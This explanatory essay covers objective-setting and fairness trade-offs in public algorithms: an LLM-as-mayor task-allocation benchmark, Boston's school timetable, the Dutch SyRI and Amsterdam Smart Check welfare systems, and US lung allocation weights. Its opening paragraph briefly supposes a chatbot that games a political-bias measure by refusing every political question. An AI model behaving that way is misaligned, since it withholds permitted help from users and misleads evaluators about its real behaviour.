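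Dai and Xiao argue more generally that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can fully achieve it. They borrow from Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and cite research on fairness in which standards that can't all hold exactly can often hold approximately. They would keep several conflicting measures of neutrality instead of choosing one, partly because developers who train a model on a single measure tend to get a model that exploits the measure's weaknesses. For example, a chatbot could score perfectly on avoiding political bias by refusing every political question, but it would then score badly on helpfulness. Developers can also change a model's politics somewhat. Ceron and colleagues cite studies in which further training made models slightly less left-leaning.

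Paired tests have limits. Some pairs shouldn't receive equal treatment, because one side has its facts wrong. A pair can also look balanced when both answers share an assumption. If a chatbot writes equally good speeches for a tax cut and for a public works programme, and both speeches promise faster growth, the test will show no bias between left and right. A resident who cares more about the wetland than about growth might still find both speeches one-sided. To find out how a model balances competing aims, researchers have to ask it to distribute something.

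### Twenty models as mayor

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues, most of them from the Chinese technology company Tencent, asked each of 20 language models to act as the mayor of a small town and assign a series of tasks to a team of 12. The team members were smaller language models with different abilities, and the tasks were mathematical problems and questions that required combining several facts. A member earned a commission for each assignment, whether or not it solved the task. If it failed, the mayor could choose another member.

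The instructions asked for tasks to be shared out "fairly and efficiently", without specifying how much of one to give up for the other. After each assignment, the mayor received updated figures on both. Shi and colleagues measured fairness as 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received. Efficiency is the number of tasks solved divided by the computing cost. The final score is

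fairness × efficiency

which has the same structure as the AI Economist's equality times productivity. They also tried simple rules in place of a model. The table includes three of these rules and five of the models.

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: member with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: most efficient members so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
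| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

DeepSeek-V3-0324 had the highest overall score of the 20 models, Hunyuan-TurboS was the most efficient and Kimi-K2 was the fairest, so the winner depends on the measure. The method of averaging may matter too. Multiplying each model's average fairness by its average efficiency would put Claude Sonnet 4 first, with 33.8 to DeepSeek's 32.0. The published scores are lower, presumably because Shi and colleagues multiplied the two figures in each of the 63 series of tasks before averaging. An appendix to their paper lists slightly different results for the standard instructions, with Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly ahead.

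Some comparisons don't depend on how fairness and efficiency are weighted. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than GPT-5 on both, and the rule that always picks the member with the fewest tasks did better than random choice on both. These comparisons are similar to Pareto improvements, and they are the safest conclusions to draw from the table.

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and all 20 scored below two of the simple rules. These scores reflect less badly on the models than they seem to, because nobody told the models that the two figures would be multiplied. A mayor who cared mostly about solving the tasks might reasonably prefer Hunyuan-TurboS's results to those of random choice, which solved about half as much for the same cost. But the efficiency rule did far better than any model, so that mayor should prefer it to either.

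### Whether the models were utilitarian

The results only partly support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models have a strong "utilitarian" tendency, meaning that they put the group's productivity ahead of equality. The models did share out tasks less equally than random choice did, but a model that maximised productivity should have come much closer to the efficiency rule's score of 122, and the best reached only 69. GPT-5 shared out tasks far less equally than random choice, with a Gini coefficient of 0.585 against 0.183, but its efficiency was only 44 against 34.

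Another finding by Shi and colleagues suggests that giving too much weight to qualifications explains the models' choices better than a moral preference for output over equality. At the start, each mayor saw the members' results on standard tests but not their running costs. The number of tasks that GPT-5 gave each member correlated at 0.80 with those results, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. Several models apparently kept choosing members with high test results even when others did the work more cheaply.

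Shi and colleagues also report that models became more utilitarian when they had to explain their decisions briefly. A utilitarian would accept less equality in return for more efficiency, but their detailed figures show only the loss of equality. With the shortest explanations, eight of nine models shared out tasks less equally than before, while efficiency rose in five and fell in four. Average efficiency went from 55.1 to 54.3.

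The word "utilitarian" doesn't fit the benchmark very well. Utilitarians add up well-being, and here a member's well-being is the number of tasks it receives. The total depends on how many tasks the mayor assigns, not on who gets them, so a utilitarian concerned only with the members would have no reason to favour the strongest. If each extra task did a member less good than the one before, the utilitarian would share the tasks equally. Solving more tasks at a lower cost might benefit the rest of the town, but the benchmark doesn't specify by how much, so it can't show whether the benefit would justify the inequality.

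All 20 models date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the ranking is a poor guide to the chatbots people use now. Changing the instructions also changed the results. When Shi and colleagues added a threat of penalties for high inequality, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its efficiency fell from 72 to 53. Across the ten models tested this way, threats raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about six points. So a town that appointed one of these models as mayor would have to ask who wrote its instructions as well as what it learned from its training data.

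## Public systems whose objectives were disputed

The language models that played mayor divided work among other programs, which could not contest the result. When a city or a government puts an objective into practice, the people who do badly under it can protest, vote or go to court. Disputes over school hours, welfare fraud and donated lungs are well documented, including who chose the objective and who objected.

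### Boston's school timetable

Like many American school districts, Boston saves money by using each bus several times a morning. If three schools each need 20 buses and all start at 8:30, the city has to run 60. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all three, but only one school gets to start at 8:30.

In winter 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a public competition for a better way to plan bus routes and realign school start times, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Three of its members, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019) that setting start times means balancing transport costs with several competing aims. In December 2017 the School Committee, whose members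 the mayor appoints, voted unanimously for a policy that favoured later starts for teenagers, who lose sleep when school begins early, and earlier finishes for young children. The district also wanted to spend less on buses.

The timetable that followed did well on these aims. The share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to 94%. But the buses still had to run in shifts, so many primary schools got the early slots, with some running from 7:15 a.m. to 1:15 p.m. Parents with jobs would have had to pay for a long afternoon of childcare or change their hours. They protested loudly, and the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable about two weeks after publishing it.

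K-12 Dive reports that Bertsimas later said, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." That may be true, but parents could have accepted every figure in the plan and still objected because they thought a teenager's extra sleep mattered less than a six-year-old's afternoon.

The plan also had a better claim to fairness than its critics allowed. Kade Crockford and Joi Ito argued in the Boston Globe that people were blaming an algorithm for doing what officials had asked of it, and that under the old timetable white pupils were the most likely to have a popular start time. The new timetable would have spread those times more evenly. The size of a protest doesn't show how many people would have gained from a change, and those people had less reason to protest because they hadn't yet built their routines around the new times.

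A designer could include disruption in the objective by penalising each timetable for how much it changes each school's hours. A heavy penalty would have protected families who had arranged their work around the existing hours, but also the existing inequality. The district would therefore have had to decide how much families were entitled to rely on the old hours. Instead, it kept the old timetable without anyone having to defend it.

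### SyRI and the right to privacy

The Dutch government's system for finding welfare fraud, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), was largely secret, unlike Boston's plan. At the request of municipalities, benefits agencies or the tax authority, the Minister of Social Affairs linked their records on people's work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. The system then produced "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating.

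According to The Hague District Court (2020), the judgment that ended the system, the government disclosed that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and excluded anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. Possible indicators included a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood combined with several newly registered vehicles. The government did not publish the actual indicators, the model or the data used in each project, and did not have to tell people that it had filed a report on them.

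Civil-rights groups, two citizens and a trade union federation challenged the law behind SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court cited undisputed figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and agreed that there was a pressing need to act. It also rejected the argument that the government first had to show that SyRI worked.

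But the convention requires a fair balance between such an aim and the intrusion on private life, and the court found that the law failed to strike one. Nobody outside the government could check how the model reached its results, so people had no good way to defend themselves against a risk report. The court also could not tell whether the model linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". If 3% of claimants break the rules in each of two districts, and inspectors check 1,000 people in one and none in the other, they will find about 30 cases in the first and none in the second, which will seem to confirm that the first was the problem district.

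The court treated privacy as a constraint on the search for fraud, as a designer might treat civil liberties, rather than giving it a monetary value. Applying that constraint still required weighing privacy against the aim of detecting fraud. The court might have accepted a more open system with the same aim. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

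### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

Amsterdam tried to build a system that might survive such a ruling. Its program, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to an investigator. The investigator could demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

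Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how carefully the city developed a welfare AI system intended to be fair. The system used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and consulted Deloitte and several public bodies, all of which approved.

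The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and advocates, gave feedback that led the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it asked for the whole experiment to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate. The city went ahead. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, and thought the city council was being informed rather than consulted.

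Amsterdam also had to define bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures. "Wrongly flagged" means an investigator found no good reason for the flag.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
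| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To reduce the gap between nationalities, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to other applicants, and it did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. In tests, the gap almost disappeared. But the first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, and that difference grew after the change.

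In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. The program flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its bias also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

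Part of this failure was technical. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so the program's threshold was probably too low for real applicants. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias. Some of the team wanted another year to work on the program.

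The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city against Smart Check, suggested a different objective, asking why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

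### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam's four measures give different answers about who was treated worse, and better programming might not have changed that. Suppose a city screens two groups of 1,000 people each, and 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second have made a serious error in their applications. The program seems to treat the groups alike, because in each group it flags 60% of the people who made a serious error, and 60% of its flags are correct.

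| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 800 | 900 |
| True cases flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Innocent people flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 10% | 4.4% |

If 60% of flags are correct, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. The first group has twice as many true cases, so it gets twice as many right flags and therefore twice as many wrong ones. Because it also has slightly fewer innocent people, an innocent person in that group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in the other group.

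The general relation, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017, is

F = T · (1 − C)/C · p/(1 − p)

where F is the share of innocent people flagged, T is the share of true cases flagged, C is the share of flags that are correct, and p is the share of true cases in the group. If T and C are the same for two groups and p differs, F has to differ as well. The exceptions are a program that never flags an innocent person, for which C is 1 and F is 0, and one that never finds a true case.

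The city could equalise F by flagging only about 36 innocent people in the first group. If it still caught all 120 true cases there, 77% of its flags in that group would be correct, against 60% in the second group. Members of the second group could then complain that flags against them were less reliable. The city would also need better information to catch as many true cases with fewer mistakes. Without it, the city would have to set a stricter threshold for the first group, which would miss some true cases and hold the two groups to different standards.

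It could also equalise F by flagging 90 innocent people in the second group instead of 40. Both groups would then be at 10%, but only because the city had harassed 50 more innocent people. An objective that required only equal rates would not rule this out.

The measure Amsterdam chose divides a group's wrong flags by everyone in the group, which gives 8% for the first group and 4% for the second. Cutting the first group's wrong flags to 40 would bring both groups to 4%. An innocent person would still be slightly more likely to be flagged in the first group (5%) than in the second (4.4%).

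The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but a crude program can often be improved in ways that narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. Better data are worth having because they can help with such improvements, but they can't settle which gap a city should care about most once the easy improvements have been made. An innocent applicant will probably care about F, while an investigator with a fixed number of hours will care about C.

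The number of true cases also depends on judgement. Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that their labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with one group, the program would have started with too high a value of p for that group.

### A law against some social scoring

Lawmakers can also forbid an objective outright. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some "social scoring". The ban covers AI systems that rate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. It also applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, as when a city refuses someone housing because of their behaviour on social media.

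An agency therefore can't defend a general score for good citizenship by showing that it reduces fraud or litter. But the law doesn't ban all government scoring of citizens. A tax office can still use tax records to choose whom to audit, though somebody has to judge whether the records are related to that purpose and whether the consequences are proportionate. The Hague court made much the same judgement about SyRI. The European Parliament and the member states' governments made the political choice when they passed the law, and left regulators and judges to decide borderline cases.

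### Who gets a lung

American rules for allocating donated organs state their weights more openly than almost any other public policy. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which operates under a 1984 federal law, ranks patients whenever an organ becomes available. Since March 2023, it has ranked lung patients by a score out of 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights and their replacements, which took effect in May 2026.

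| What earns points | From 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, immune system or height that rules out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 | 15 |

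Setting the weights took years and involved many people. Alcorn (2020), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, asked the public to comment on the parts of the score, and OPTN (2021) put the proposal to the network's board. In between, analysts inferred weights from people's choices, much as researchers have done with kidney patients. Valapour writes that several rounds of this produced 15% for biology and 20% for patient access, the category that covers children and past donors. The lung committee then asked for more analysis of how different weights on urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. The final policy gave patient access 25%, so the committee used the public's answers as evidence but did not treat them as binding.

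The formulas contain exact exchange rates. Under the 2023 weights, a patient's points for urgency were

25 · (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the number of days the patient could expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Someone expected to survive the whole year got nothing, someone expected to live half of it got 4.2 points, and someone expected to live a quarter of it got 10.6. The curve rises steeply because the score gives special priority to the patients closest to death. Each expected year of life after the transplant, up to five, earned 5 points. A child's 20 points therefore counted as much as four extra years of expected survival. A hospital ethics board could debate for a long time whether children should come first without ever naming a figure like that.

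The lung score gives no points for time spent waiting. The kidney rules introduced in 2014 gave one point for each year of waiting, and about 202 points to patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney. Waiting time is less neutral than it may look, because it depends on when the count begins. For years, many hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a healthier result than others with the same blood test, so some Black patients joined the list later than they should have. In 2023 the network began to credit them with the lost time.

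The lung score seems to have worked well overall. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early results, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after surgery. But an early fault in the score meant that patients with blood type O, who can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, began to get fewer transplants. The network raised their points in September 2023. People who disagreed about the weights could all accept this correction, because the score had failed to do what its designers intended.

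The change of May 2026 has been much more divisive. Officials had found that organs were increasingly going to patients out of the ranked order, and that the rise had coincided with the new score. In November 2025 the board voted for an emergency measure to make the ranking easier to follow, which raised the weight on ease of delivery from 10% to 15% and reduced the other weights in proportion.

That sounds like a modest adjustment, but the board also replaced the scale that turns distance into points. Applying the old and new formulas gives these results:

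| Distance between hospitals | Points before | Points now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nautical miles | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| 400 nautical miles | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 nautical miles | 7.2 | 3.8 |

Being 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 100 used to lower a patient's score by 1.7 points and now lowers it by 9.5. The weight rose by half, but the penalty for this distance became almost six times as large, which someone who read only the published percentages would not have expected. The change can reverse the order of two patients who are alike except that the more distant one has 5 more points for urgency under the old weights. That patient used to rank first by 3.3 points and now ranks second by 4.7.

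Patients and doctors objected. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, says that the network's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change and that the board skipped the usual public consultation beforehand. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two transplant directors in Florida warned that older patients with scarred lungs might wait longer because they often depend on organs from far away. Another commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wanted the old weights back, but said that if the board insisted on 15%, it should take the extra points only from the priority for children.

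In 2017 a lawsuit by a young patient in New York led the network to stop offering lungs first within local districts. Sharing organs more widely reduces waste, because a lung that suits nobody nearby may suit somebody further away. But Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, shows with a mathematical model that treating all patients equally can leave regions with plenty of donors worse off, because it takes too many of their organs. Okada proposes a method for finding priorities that maximise total benefit while leaving every region at least about as well off as it would be alone, since regions that lose out might refuse to take part. The method accepts the existing advantage of regions with plenty of donors as the starting point, which patients in a region with few donors may not think fair.

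HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, announced in *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* that the new weights had taken effect as a temporary measure. The public comment period closed in July 2026, and the change will lapse in May 2027 unless the board adopts or replaces it.

### Whether it helps to spell out the objective

Sinha could make this comment only because the weights were public. In *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller argue more generally that policymakers often pursue conflicting aims without specifying how to trade one for another. A machine-learning system needs an explicit objective, so officials who want to use one must confront trade-offs that a vaguer policy would hide.

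Amsterdam had never systematically tried to correct its caseworkers' bias, and measured it only to have something to compare with its Smart Check program. The city then dropped Smart Check, whose bias it could measure, and kept the biased process it had before. This is a reason to doubt that algorithms are less accountable than people.

Coyle and Weller recognise that vagueness can make compromise possible, because people may support a policy that they each interpret differently. The federal rule on organ allocation requires the transplant network to make the best use of organs, avoid waste, promote patients' access and place organs efficiently. It doesn't rank these aims, and officials might never have agreed on it if it had. In Boston, the School Committee voted unanimously for later hours at high schools and earlier hours at primary schools, but the agreement collapsed once families could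 look up the hours for their own school.

The lung network turns vague aims into exact rules better than Boston did. A federal rule sets the broad aims, a specialist committee works out the weights, the public can comment, and the board can revise the result. The board still overrode its committee in 2025, but opponents knew exactly what had changed and where to object.

### The cases nobody hears about

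Boston's bus routes came from the same competition and team as its failed timetable. According to The 74, an education news site, the routing program did in 30 minutes what had taken ten staff 3,000 hours. In the summer of 2017 the district used it to cut its bus fleet by 7%, and Bertsimas and his colleagues put the savings at $5 million a year. The routes also involve value trade-offs, since a longer ride for some children can save a bus. Few people objected, the district kept using the program, and far fewer articles discuss it than discuss the timetable.

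Journalists and academics study systems that cause a scandal, so we can't use famous cases to estimate how often public algorithms provoke a dispute over their objectives. Hundreds of programs may be routing ambulances or scheduling repairs without dispute. Harmful systems can also escape attention. People who appeared in a SyRI risk report usually didn't know the report existed, so they could hardly complain about it.
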